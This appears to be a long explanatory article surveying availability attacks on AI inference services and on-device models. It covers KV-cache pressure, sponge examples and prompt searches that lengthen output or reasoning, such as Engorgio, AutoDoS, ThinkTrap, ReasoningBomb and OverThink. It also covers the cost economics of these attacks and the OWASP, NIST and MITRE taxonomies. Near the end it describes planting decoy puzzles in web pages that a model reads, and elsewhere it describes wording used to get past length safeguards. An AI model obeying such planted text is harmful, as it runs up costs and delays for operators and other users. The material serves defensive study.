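# Availability attacks on AI inference services and on-device AI

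## How an AI model serves requests, and what it means to deny that service

An availability attack on an AI system deliberately makes the system slow, unreachable or unaffordable for its legitimate users. The attacker does not need to steal data or change any answers. The attack targets inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. Inference on large models is expensive because it ties up specialised chips (accelerators, usually graphics processors), and some requests occupy these chips far longer than others that look similar from outside. Such attacks affect both cloud services with thousands of customers and models that run on a phone or in a car.

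### One question through a cloud service

Suppose a customer types "Where is my parcel?" into an online shop's support chatbot, which uses a model the shop rents from a cloud provider. The shop's server first combines the question with standing instructions, the conversation so far and the customer's order record to make a prompt of perhaps 1,500 tokens. A token is the unit of text, usually a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes.

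The shop's server sends this prompt to the provider's API endpoint, a web address where programs submit requests. The provider checks the shop's API key, a secret string that identifies it as one of the many tenants sharing the service. This step, called authentication, also determines who is billed, usually by the number of tokens read and written. The provider then applies a rate limit by counting the shop's recent requests, and often its tokens, and rejecting anything above the allowance. A request that passes waits in a queue until a scheduler finds room for it on an accelerator.

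The model then works in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt, processing many tokens in parallel, and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it generates the rest one token at a time, because each new token depends on all those before it. Decode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the answer as complete, or when the answer reaches a length limit. Most chatbots show the text as it arrives, so the customer can start reading before the answer is complete. Some deployments also run a guardrail, which is a filter or second model that checks requests or answers and can block them.

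The provider can count the tokens in a prompt before processing it, but it can't count the tokens in the answer until the model has generated them. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, points out that this number depends on the model's own output, which an attacker can steer.

### Many requests on one chip

While it answers, the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. These results are called the KV cache (short for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers the model uses to relate one token to another) and are kept in the accelerator's memory. For each token, a model with 32 layers that stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer, each a list of 128 two-byte numbers, needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. The shop's 1,500-token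 prompt therefore takes up about 200 megabytes, and an 8,000-token conversation takes up about a gigabyte.

Decoding for one customer at a time would leave most of the chip's computing capacity idle, because much of each step is spent fetching the model's weights from memory. Servers therefore decode for many customers at once and share each fetch among them. Under continuous batching, requests join and leave the running batch at every decoding step, so a short answer can finish without waiting for a long one in the same batch. This also means that each customer's requests share a chip with requests from strangers.

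Each request's KV cache grows with every token, and the scheduler admits requests to the batch before their final lengths are known, so memory can run out halfway through an answer. The scheduler may then preempt a request, pausing it and freeing its memory. To resume, the server has to copy the saved cache back or recompute it from the text, and the customer sees the answer stall while it does. Gu and colleagues list KV-cache capacity, schedulers and guardrails among the shared resources whose use burdens other tenants as well as the sender.

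### How operators measure delay

Two figures describe what the customer experiences. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from sending the question to seeing the first piece of the answer; it includes the wait in the queue and prefill. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average gap between tokens after that. For an answer of *n* tokens,

total time ≈ TTFT + (*n* − 1) × TPOT.

Suppose the chatbot has a TTFT of 0.6 seconds and a TPOT of 0.03 seconds. A 200-token answer takes about 6.6 seconds. If a crowded batch doubles the TPOT, the same answer takes about 12.5 seconds, which is irritating, but the customer can still read it as it appears. A long queue raises the TTFT instead, leaving the customer with nothing to read during the wait. Gu and colleagues call an interactive assistant unusable if it needs thirty seconds to begin responding.

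Average delay can hide slow requests, so operators also watch the 99th-percentile delay, which 99 of every 100 requests stay at or below. If one request in a hundred is slow and slow requests occur at random, a customer who sends ten messages has about a one-in-ten chance of getting at least one slow response (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). An attack that affects only some requests can sharply raise the 99th-percentile delay while barely changing the average.

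Goodput is the number of useful requests completed per unit of time, where "useful" generally means that the answer arrived soon enough to matter. A server that completes 50 requests a second, 20 of them after the customer has given up, has a goodput of 30 requests a second. During an attack, a server's goodput can collapse even while all its chips are busy producing tokens at full speed.

### The same question on a phone

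Now suppose the shop puts a smaller model inside its mobile app, and the customer types the same question. The app sends the prompt to an on-device runtime, the software library that loads the model and runs it on the phone's hardware. The runtime does the heavy arithmetic on an accelerator chip where it can, and otherwise on the phone's main processor. Prefill, decode and the KV cache work as before, except that the cache competes for memory with the photos app and the browser.

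A request to an AI model running on a phone drains the battery and heats the device, but involves no API key, provider's queue or per-token bill. A phone that gets too hot slows its chips down, and one that runs short of memory may close the app. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of 71 studies, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note that local inference can answer faster, keeps data private and reduces exposure to attacks over the network, but that the device's computing power, memory and energy limit what it can run. A request that needs heavy computation can slow a cloud model for hundreds of other people, whereas on a phone it mostly harms the owner, who cannot add a second accelerator when the first one is full.

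### What counts as an availability attack

An attack can affect the shop's customers through delay, outage or unaffordable cost. In a delay, the chatbot answers too late to be useful. In an outage, the customer gets an error message or no response. Unaffordable cost is harder for customers to notice, because the chatbot may work perfectly while the shop's bill grows beyond what it can pay. Security writers call this denial of wallet. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar effects on users: higher latency, unstable availability and increased cost.

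The same attack can cause delays, a larger bill or an outage, depending on the limits the shop sets. If the shop's system automatically rents more capacity under load, the shop avoids delays but gets a larger bill. If the shop sets a hard spending cap, an attack that would have emptied its account shuts down the chatbot instead. A low bill or a fast response time on its own is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

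Availability attacks differ from attacks on integrity and confidentiality. An attacker who makes a shop's chatbot promise a refund the shop does not offer violates its integrity, while one who extracts another customer's address violates confidentiality. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference for these divisions. It sorts attackers' goals into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. For attacks on generative models, it adds misuse enablement, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on use.

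An attack that slows a model may leave its answer unchanged, often by design. Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor that checks only whether answers are correct may therefore miss it. They also distinguish these attacks from classical denial of service, in which an attacker typically exhausts bandwidth or connections with a large volume of traffic. One well-formed request of ordinary size can make a model do a disproportionate amount of computation, and filters that count requests or bytes will often let it through. The distinction is useful, but flooding a model with simple requests or crashing its server with a malformed one also denies service to users.

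Intent separates an attack from accidental overload. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, as an example of accidental overload. They say heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation this reasoning would need saturated the available capacity and disrupted the service. Their source is a post on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance's website, which is weak evidence for the details, but the mechanism is plausible. Customers locked out of a chatbot cannot tell a popular launch from an attack, and the operator may not be able to either, at least in the first hour.

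A second sense of "availability" causes more confusion. In the older literature on machine learning security, an availability attack often means poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data until the model is too inaccurate to use. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case against spam filters. Researchers wrote training emails, labelled as spam, that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter learned to block real messages. Its speed and cost stayed normal. The NIST taxonomy puts this kind of poisoning and slowdown attacks in the same category, yet they call for nearly opposite monitoring, because accuracy scores usually reveal poisoning but can stay the same during a slowdown attack. Here, "availability attack" means an attack on access, speed or cost, not accuracy.

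### Official names for the problem

Security teams mostly use labels from three organisations, and none of the labels has quite the same boundaries as the definition above.

OWASP, an open community for software security, publishes a ranked list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models. The 2025 edition replaced the 2023 entry "Model Denial of Service" with "Unbounded Consumption". Sauter's *Beyond DoS* attributes the change to the wider range of harms, including financial loss. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes the weakness as an application letting users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences". This includes floods, oversized inputs, unusually demanding queries and denial of wallet. It also includes querying a model to build a copy of it, which is theft and may not disrupt the service.

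OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its ranking on August 3, 2026, in which "Unbounded Consumption" keeps its name and moves from tenth place to sixth. According to the security vendor Invicti, the revised entry focuses on cost asymmetry, the gap between what a request costs the sender and what it costs the victim, and on the drain that reasoning models can cause. OWASP says the new ranking combines data from thousands of real incidents with expert judgment. Sixth place therefore reflects how seriously the community takes the risk, not how often such attacks happen.

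NIST's term is "availability breakdown", which Vassilev and colleagues define for generative models as interference that disrupts other users' "timely and consistent access" to a system's outputs or functions. Their closest match to a request that takes a lot of computation is the category of energy-latency attacks, which raise a model's energy use or response time through queries alone. The taxonomy's index lists this category only for predictive models, which classify or forecast, but the omission may mean little because NIST flagged an error on that index page in June 2025. The diagram for generative models shows "increased computation" as a route to availability breakdown, and the text describes hidden instructions, planted in material the model reads, that set it a time-consuming task before it answers. A more important gap is that the taxonomy deliberately leaves attacks on the surrounding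 platform to conventional cybersecurity, which would include a bug that crashes the shop's inference server. As of November 2026, the taxonomy's publication record showed no 2026 revision.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Two of its entries apply directly, and MITRE reproduces both in D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defences. MITRE D3FEND's *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests, as well as inputs that demand heavy and useless computation, where the purpose is to degrade or shut down the service. MITRE D3FEND's *Cost Harvesting* covers pressure on a service with the purpose of running up the victim's costs. It has three subdivisions:

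- MITRE D3FEND's *Excessive Queries* describes large numbers of ordinary requests.
- MITRE D3FEND's *Resource-Intensive Queries* describes requests that each take unusual effort to process, and warns that a few of these may be harder to detect and block than a flood.
- MITRE D3FEND's *Agentic Resource Consumption* concerns AI agents, systems that act through software tools, when an attacker pushes them into needless and expensive tool calls.

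In practice the two main entries overlap heavily. The same burst of traffic could belong to either, depending on whether the attacker wanted to take the chatbot offline or cost the shop money, and the motive is rarely clear from server logs. MITRE distinguishes more clearly between cost harvesting and resource hijacking, in which the attacker uses the victim's computing capacity for their own purposes. By that definition, someone who steals the shop's API key to get free answers is hijacking resources, even if the invoice looks the same as it would after cost harvesting.

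Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that work ending with the April 2026 updates helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, with much of the expansion aimed at agents and language models. They do not name the additions, so it is unclear whether the cost-harvesting subdivisions were among them. The catalogue now has monthly releases, so it is worth checking the current version before citing an entry by its number.

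## Why one request can cost far more than another

The shop's chatbot may receive two twenty-word questions and need a hundred times as much computation to answer one as the other. This is partly because engineers have designed models and chips to do less work on easy inputs. In *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey of the field, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) point out that these savings are also a weakness. An attacker can look for inputs that prevent these savings and push the system towards its worst-case performance.

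### Where the extra work comes from

For language models, the length of the answer usually matters most. A 4,000-token answer needs 20 times as many decoding steps as a 200-token one, and the later steps take slightly more work because the KV cache has grown.

The input can also contain more tokens than its length suggests. The program that splits text into tokens has a fixed vocabulary of common words and fragments, and it breaks anything not in that vocabulary into smaller pieces. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "Athazagoraphobia", which takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one letter mistyped.

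The time and energy a request takes can also depend on how many zeros the network produces while processing it. Each layer passes numbers called activations to the next layer, which multiplies them by its weights. Many image models use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative activation with zero. Since anything multiplied by zero is zero, some specialised chips skip those multiplications to save time and energy. They save less when an input produces fewer zeros. This matters only on hardware that skips these multiplications, and Gu and colleagues note that ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros.

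Some networks are designed to vary the amount of computation by input. A network with early exits can answer after a few layers if its confidence is high enough, while an ambiguous input goes through every layer. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks ("experts") and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If most tokens go to the same experts, those become a bottleneck while others sit idle. Gu and colleagues cite one attack on routing that increased latency two to four times. Object detectors, which find things like cars or pedestrians in an image, propose many overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates, so an image that produces thousands of false boxes adds a lot of work.

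Gu and colleagues group most of these cases under the name "intermediate-work amplification". An input that looks ordinary in size and settings makes some internal stage handle far more items (tokens, boxes or active experts) than usual. Comparing boxes takes work roughly proportional to the square of their number, while generating text takes work roughly proportional to the number of tokens. A language model is exposed mainly because an answer can take so many steps.

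### Older attacks on worst-case performance

Attackers exploited gaps between average and worst-case computation long before neural networks were common. One target was the hash table, which uses a formula to spread stored items across many slots so that a program can find any item quickly. If an attacker chooses items that all land in the same slot, the program may have to compare each new item with every earlier one. Storing 10,000 items then takes about 50 million comparisons instead of roughly 10,000 quick steps. A short string can also make some programs that search text for patterns try an enormous number of possible matches.

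Gu and colleagues consider these algorithmic-complexity attacks the classical attacks most similar to attacks on inference. Neither kind requires a large number of requests. Suppose the shop allows each visitor 60 questions a minute. A visitor who asks all 60 uses 12,000 output tokens a minute if each answer is 200 tokens long, and 1.2 million if each is 20,000 tokens long.

The hash table attack is easier to fix. A programmer can make the slot formula unpredictable, which removes the attack without changing any result. A limit on answer length can stop an attacker, but it can also cut off a legitimate user who needs a long answer.

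### Sponge examples

Research on these attacks largely began in 2020 with Shumailov and colleagues, who called their inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy and time. They started with random inputs, measured how much energy or time each one took, kept those that took the most and recombined them over many rounds. They tested language models on several tasks and compared the results with ordinary text and with random characters of the same length. The table shows some of their measurements of energy use on a graphics processor, as multiples of the energy used for ordinary text.

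| Task and input length | Random characters | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical, 15 characters | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to, 50 characters | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| Translating English to French, 15 characters | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Translating English to German (2018 model), 15 characters | 1.4 | 30.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a roughly 30-fold increase in energy and delay, therefore describes the most vulnerable models and tasks. The attack was also weaker when the researchers could not test inputs on the target. Sponge examples they developed on one translation model raised the energy use of three others by 1.8 to 2.8 times.

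Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, with texts of only 50 characters. The response time rose from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. Four separate runs found similarly slow inputs. The factor is less reliable than the finding of a slowdown, because it divides the longest delay under attack by the average for ordinary text. Dividing by the slowest ordinary response time would probably have given a smaller number.

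The effect on image models was much weaker. Most of these models first resize every image to fixed dimensions, so an attacker can't make them process a larger input and has to rely on reducing the number of zeros. Shumailov and colleagues estimated that this raised energy use by 1–3% on a simulated chip that skips zeros. On real graphics processors, the differences were too small to observe reliably.

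Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) report in *The SkipSponge Attack* that they tried and failed to reproduce the original results, and that the complete code was not public. They give no details of the attempt. Their own experiments cover image classifiers, image generators and autoencoders (networks that compress and rebuild data), so the failure is weak evidence against the findings on language models.

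Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, had more success reproducing the image attacks. They rebuilt both of the original methods, tested them on seven image classifiers and closely matched the published shares of non-zero activations. They also found that nearly uniform images worked about as well, which made the original methods' elaborate search unnecessary. On one common classifier, ordinary photographs left 59% of activations above zero after ReLU, the original attacks about 67%, and nearly uniform images 71%. A uniform image contains no patterns for the network's filters to respond to, so their outputs cluster near zero. The next step in these networks often shifts these outputs slightly upwards, leaving few negative values for ReLU to remove.

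The image attack thus works as described, but it gives an attacker little advantage over sending a picture of a blank wall. Neither follow-up study repeated the language-model or Azure experiments. The 30-fold figure is still plausible because most of it comes from longer inputs and outputs, and longer answers visibly take more time.

### Choosing a fair baseline

The usual measure of an attack is its amplification factor. Gu and colleagues define it as

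amplification factor = cost of the attack request ÷ median cost of comparable ordinary requests.

"Cost" can mean time, energy, tokens or some other count of work. Requests are comparable if they involve a similar kind of task and run on the same model and hardware, with the same settings and load. The researcher should choose the comparison requests before seeing the results of the attack.

A poor choice of baseline can greatly inflate the amplification factor. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short puzzles that make other models reason at great length. One set of puzzles averaged 60 tokens and drew responses of about 17,100 tokens, which the paper reports as an amplification of 286.7 times. That figure is the length of the response divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. By the same measure, the shop's chatbot would score 40 if it gave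 a 200-token answer to a five-token question, with no attacker involved.

Comparisons with other requests give much smaller factors. Liu and colleagues' most effective set of puzzles produced about 18,800 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary questions. It produced only about 1.6 times as many as problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, which averaged about 11,900. The comparison with ordinary questions is the relevant one for the shop, whose customers ask about parcels, while a mathematics tutoring service should pay more attention to the comparison with AIME problems.

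The amplification factor can also depend on the operator's limit on answer length. If an attack always reaches that limit, the factor is the limit divided by the length of an ordinary answer. Gu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,455 public translation models in which 1,370 had limits of 500–600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

Ratios can also hide absolute delays. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues describe, an attack on early exits raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds on each of two sets of images. That was about 22 times the normal delay on one set, where ordinary images took 0.5 milliseconds, but only 1.5 times on the other, where they took 7.4 milliseconds. Delay does not always grow in proportion to internal work. Another attack gave an object detector about 188 times as many boxes to compare, but the whole process took only 2.7 times as long.

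### From a slow stage to a failed service

Gu and colleagues' most useful contribution is to connect the slowdown of one stage with the slowdown of the whole system. Suppose a request normally takes time *T*, and one stage accounts for a share *f* of it. An attack that makes this stage *A* times slower changes the total from *T* to (1 − *f*)*T* + *AfT*. Dividing by *T* gives

overall slowdown = 1 + *f*(*A* − 1).

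If the attacked stage normally takes 5% of a request's time and the attack makes that stage take 100 times as long, the whole request takes only 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95 times as long.

The formula also shows how strong an attack must be to miss a deadline *D*:

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*.

If the deadline is three times the normal duration, a request misses it only when the stage in this example takes more than 1 + 2/0.05 = 41 times as long as usual. Every request would still finish on time after a 40-fold slowdown of that stage, even though that figure would look alarming in a research paper.

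An attack on an experimental self-driving system slowed the object-tracking stage by an average factor of 454, but dilution limited the average slowdown of the whole camera system to a factor of 28. These averages fit the formula if tracking normally takes about 6% of the total time. Dilution protects a chatbot much less. In the earlier example of a 200-token answer, decoding takes 91% of the total time, so if decoding takes ten times as long, the whole response takes 9.2 times as long.

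The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that nothing else changes. Real services have queues, limits and other users, so Gu and colleagues set out six conditions that decide whether a costly input becomes a service failure:

1. The affected stage has to account for enough of the total time, because the stages that the attack doesn't touch dilute its effect.
2. The attack has to slow the stage enough to miss the deadline before it hits a built-in ceiling, such as a maximum answer length.
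3. An existing cap or timeout may turn the delay into a different kind of failure, such as a truncated answer or a refused request.
4. Queues and stored data can accumulate the extra work, so the service may stay slow after the attack stops.
5. Shared hardware can pass the delay on to other customers, whose waiting time then matters more than the attacker's.
6. The harm depends on what the system does with a late result: a car that stops safely is out of service, while one that keeps driving may crash.

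An attack does not need to meet all six. The first two determine whether a single request can miss its deadline. The others determine what happens next and who suffers, and they can make a modest attack worse. In one case that Gu and colleagues cite, an attack little more than doubled the demand on a cloud service that was already close to capacity. The 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users rose by 2.3 to 12.8 times, depending on how requests arrived.

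### Who pays for the attack

A costly request is useful to an attacker only if someone else bears enough of the cost. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the price of a request under per-token billing as input tokens times one rate plus output tokens times another. At its example rates of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, a 20,000-token answer costs about three cents.

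An attacker with their own account pays the provider those three cents. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that such an attack is worthwhile only if the damage exceeds the bill, for example because it delays many other customers. Per-token pricing doesn't protect the shop in this way, because visitors to its website use the chatbot for free while the shop pays the provider for every token. Ten thousand answers of 20,000 tokens each would cost the shop about $300, compared with about $3 if each answer were 200 tokens.

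Under a flat subscription, the attacker pays a fixed fee and the provider pays for each additional token. Liu and colleagues note that subscription services tend to limit the number of requests, not the tokens, which gives attackers a reason to send short prompts that produce very long answers. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts. Free access removes the fee, and *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), a paper on models that read both images and text, describes an attacker who spends nothing while the provider pays for all the computing. With a stolen API key, the key's owner pays the bill, and the thief's only expense is obtaining the key.

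Finding an effective attack can cost money too. Shumailov and colleagues made around 200,000 paid queries in their experiments. *ThinkTrap* (2025), which searches for prompts that make commercial models generate very long outputs, assumes that the attacker has a limited token budget for the search. The search can also slow down as it succeeds, because better prompts take longer to test. On Liu and colleagues' own server, the time for one test rose from 23 to 191 seconds as the prompts improved. They avoided this problem by training a small model that predicts response length almost instantly, so the slowdown won't stop a capable attacker.

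Gu and colleagues recommend separating the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and counting the attempts that fail. Suppose an attacker spends $500 on the search and then sends 10,000 requests at three cents each. The total is $800, or eight cents a request. If only half of the requests work, each success costs 16 cents. For the victim, only the additional cost counts, because it would have paid for an ordinary answer anyway.

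Even a large amplification factor is little help in judging the threat without these figures. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of AI agents that call software tools, priced 69 attack sessions at the providers' listed rates. The most expensive cost $3.40, about 136 times as much as the most expensive of nine ordinary sessions, which cost $0.025. A thousand attack sessions at that price would cost $3,400. If the agent is free to use, its owner could pay that amount while the attacker pays almost nothing, but an attacker who has to supply their own API key would pay it themselves.

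Gu and colleagues found that most papers report only the victim's side of this calculation. They exempt attacks on safety from the economic argument, because someone who wants to delay a particular car's brakes may be willing to spend far more than the computing time is worth.

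## Requests that make the model write or reason too long

Each output token takes a decoding step, so the simplest way to make a language model do extra work is to make it write more. To do that, an attacker has to influence when the model stops.

### How an answer ends

At each decoding step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses these probabilities to pick the next one. The answer ends when the server picks the end-of-sequence token. If that token's probability were always 1 in 300, answers would average 300 tokens, and at 1 in 3,000 they would average 3,000. In practice, the probability stays near zero in the middle of a sentence and rises sharply once the answer looks complete. An attacker can lower that probability directly or keep the model from reaching a point where stopping is likely.

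The steps a reasoning model writes before its answer also use output tokens. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OverThink* that providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide this reasoning from users. Two identical answers can therefore differ greatly in cost, and neither the customer nor, in some cases, the business that deploys the model can see why.

Attacks that lengthen output work mainly by delaying the end-of-sequence token, starting a repetitive loop or provoking needless reasoning. These mechanisms overlap. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that output can begin as excessive but relevant reasoning and then drift into a loop.

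### Delaying the end-of-sequence token

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, present Engorgio, a method that adjusts a prompt step by step to make the end token less likely at every position. It uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output probabilities. A second objective favours text that the model would be likely to write, which strengthens the link between the prompt and the long continuation. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish. Computing gradients requires full access to the model, so an attacker can use the method directly only on a model whose weights they have.

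Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, all small or old by current standards. They report outputs roughly 2–13 times longer than normal. The effect was largest on models tuned for conversation, which usually give short answers. LLaMA-2-7B, which had been trained only to continue text, already used an average of 819 of its permitted 1,024 tokens on ordinary prompts, so an attack that reached the limit every time made its output only 25% longer.

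The attack also weakened when the server picked tokens more randomly. For Samantha, one of the conversational models, the share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 90% at the least random setting to 24% at the most random setting tested. A single unexpected token can make the output diverge from the one the attacker planned for.

Engorgio prompts, which made older models produce long outputs, mostly got short replies from newer ones. Liu and colleagues sent prompts of three lengths to ten models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Average outputs ranged from 282 to 731 tokens, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions.

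Attackers can use images in a similar way. "Verbose images" contain small pixel changes that make a model that describes pictures less likely to produce the end token. In a comparison in *LingoLoop Attack*, these images raised the average output of InstructBLIP, an open model, from 86 to 332 tokens on one set of photographs and from 73 to 452 on another. Random noise had almost no effect, so attackers have to choose the pixel changes carefully. On the first set, output grew by a factor of 3.9 but energy use by a factor of only 2.9, because part of the energy a request uses does not depend on the length of the answer. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024) extends the method to video. Its altered images also lengthened the output of models that the attacker had no access to, but by a smaller amount.

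An attacker can also prolong an answer by asking for a great deal of content. AutoDoS, presented in *Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2024), expands a broad question into a tree of sub-questions and asks for a detailed answer to each. Helper models then revise the wording until the target model answers nearly all the sub-questions. The prompt also includes a misleading request for brevity to get past safeguards against long output. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the model.

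The researchers tested AutoDoS on 11 models from the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o. Many outputs stopped at exactly 8,192 or 16,384 tokens, the limits for those models, and were more than seven times as long as normal. Prompts made for one model often worked on others, but one that made GPT-4o reach its token limit produced only 10 tokens from GPT-4o-mini. The paper's best-known figure, a 250-fold slowdown, measures delay on a simulated server, not output length.

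### Starting a loop

When a model repeats a phrase, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. The survey by Zhang and colleagues links this to parts of the network that copy earlier text. It also cites evidence that models repeat text when they can't produce a plausible continuation. A loop has no natural ending, so it may run until the server cuts it off.

LoopLLM, one of the attacks in the survey, searches for prompts that lead into such loops. It relies on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy falls during a loop because one continuation is much more likely than the others. *LingoLoop Attack* similarly uses images to trap the model in a narrow range of descriptive phrases.

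Simply asking a model to repeat itself works better on some models than on others. In Zhang and colleagues' AutoDoS experiments, such requests drew an average of 5,074 tokens from a small Qwen model, 3,395 from GPT-4o-mini and only 380 from a small Ministral model. An attacker who wants a reliable effect has to search for prompts that suit the target.

*ThinkTrap* automates this search without access to the model's weights or probabilities. It sends a prompt, counts the tokens in the response and uses the count to choose the next prompts. To keep the search manageable, it varies a short list of numbers that a fixed formula converts into words. The method doesn't specify how the output should become long. The researchers observed that the responses tended to repeat ideas in varied wording, which makes the loops harder to detect than verbatim repetition.

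They tested eight models through public services in mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. On four of them, a search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to find a prompt that made the model's response reach the experiment's 4,096-token limit. That budget covers only two responses of that length and a few shorter ones, so the search must have succeeded quickly. The other four models needed up to 100,000 tokens. At the prices they list, the search cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 cents for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

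The prompts were less effective on other models. Those made for one small Llama model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, and even on other versions of Llama. They worked better on models fine-tuned on the same data from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers infer that this fine-tuning introduced the weakness. If so, a provider that trains a model on a popular dataset may introduce the same weakness.

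*ThinkTrap* is best known for reducing a service's throughput to 1% of normal with no more than ten requests a minute. Li, Wang and colleagues measured this on their own university's servers, not on a commercial service, and the slides for *ThinkTrap* describe a "simulated deployment". The conference abstract can give the wrong impression because it mentions the figure right after the tests on commercial services. One test server had four consumer graphics cards, and each attack prompt kept it busy for about four minutes, so at ten prompts a minute about 40 would be running at once. A large provider has far more capacity to absorb 40 long requests, although such requests can still delay other customers whose requests run on the same chip.

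### Provoking needless reasoning

Reasoning models spend more tokens on problems that seem to need more thought. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt that reads like a normal, difficult question. Liu and colleagues' ReasoningBomb is a model that writes puzzles for this purpose. Responses to its most effective set of puzzles averaged about 18,800 tokens across the ten models tested, but length varied widely between models. The table shows average output in tokens for five of those models, using the middle prompt length where the researchers tried several.

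| Model | Simple factual questions | Competition mathematics | Engorgio | AutoDoS | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 281 | 32,285 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 256 | 8,460 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 804 | 18,684 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 382 | 4,199 | 21,538 |
| Kimi-K2 (no separate reasoning phase) | 48 | 3,325 | 22 | 4,655 | 2,688 |

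AutoDoS drew more tokens than ReasoningBomb from three of these five models, including Claude 4.5. Most of its output was ordinary text rather than reasoning, and its prompts averaged 5,215 tokens, compared with 181 for this set of puzzles. Longer prompts cost more for an attacker who pays for input tokens, and an operator can block them by limiting prompt length.

The often-quoted increase of six to seven times combines two different comparisons. ReasoningBomb's output was about 16 times as long as the output for simple factual questions, but only 4.4 times as long as the output for a set of everyday reasoning questions. The quoted figure matches the result of averaging the output lengths for the two kinds of question before making the comparison. For the shop's parcel questions, 16 is probably the better estimate.

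Before the special training, the same model wrote puzzles that drew responses averaging about 12,200 tokens, and training raised this by roughly half. An attacker with no technical skill could achieve most of this effect by asking an ordinary model for hard puzzles or by copying problems from a mathematics competition.

In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make problems confusing instead of difficult. Their method splits school and competition mathematics problems into premises and questions. It then removes premises, adds irrelevant ones and swaps questions between problems. A genetic algorithm keeps the versions that produce the longest responses and the most signs of hesitation, and recombines them over several rounds. The model keeps re-examining a problem that may have no solution. The search needs only ordinary access and about 60 queries per model.

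The paper reports an increase in response length of up to 26.1 times. This figure compares DeepSeek-R1's longest response under attack with its longest ordinary response on one set of problems. On the same set, the average response from o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Thinking grew about four times. On a set of easy arithmetic problems, Gemini's average response grew by only 30%.

Even the larger ratio for DeepSeek-R1 is hard to trust because its baseline is unreliable. DeepSeek-R1's ordinary responses to competition problems averaged 355 tokens in this experiment, while Qwen3-Thinking used about 3,600 on the same set. On the arithmetic problems, the paper gives DeepSeek-R1's ordinary average as 202 tokens in one experiment and 685 in another. The attack's average of about 8,800 tokens on the competition problems is more informative than the ratio.

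In a cheaper version of the attack, the researchers developed prompts on a small open model and then sent them to the four larger ones. These prompts lengthened the average response to the arithmetic problems by 2.3 to 8.1 times. Confusing problems thus seem to carry over between models much better than Engorgio's gibberish.

### When someone else sends the request

An attacker can also trigger long reasoning by planting text in a source the model reads. Suppose the shop's chatbot consults a manufacturer's web page to answer questions about a product. Someone who can edit that page could add an unrelated puzzle, with a pretext for solving it before answering. Each customer who asks about the product then sets off the extra reasoning. Per-customer limits don't help much, because each customer sends only one ordinary question.

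Kumar and colleagues call this attack OverThink. They look for a decoy problem that takes many tokens, refine it by testing variants on the target or a similar model, and word the pretext so that the final answer doesn't mention it. A Sudoku puzzle drew about 21,100 tokens on average from three reasoning models, while problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which are harder for people, drew about 8,900. The researchers suggest that models reason longest when a task has many small steps that they can check and redo.

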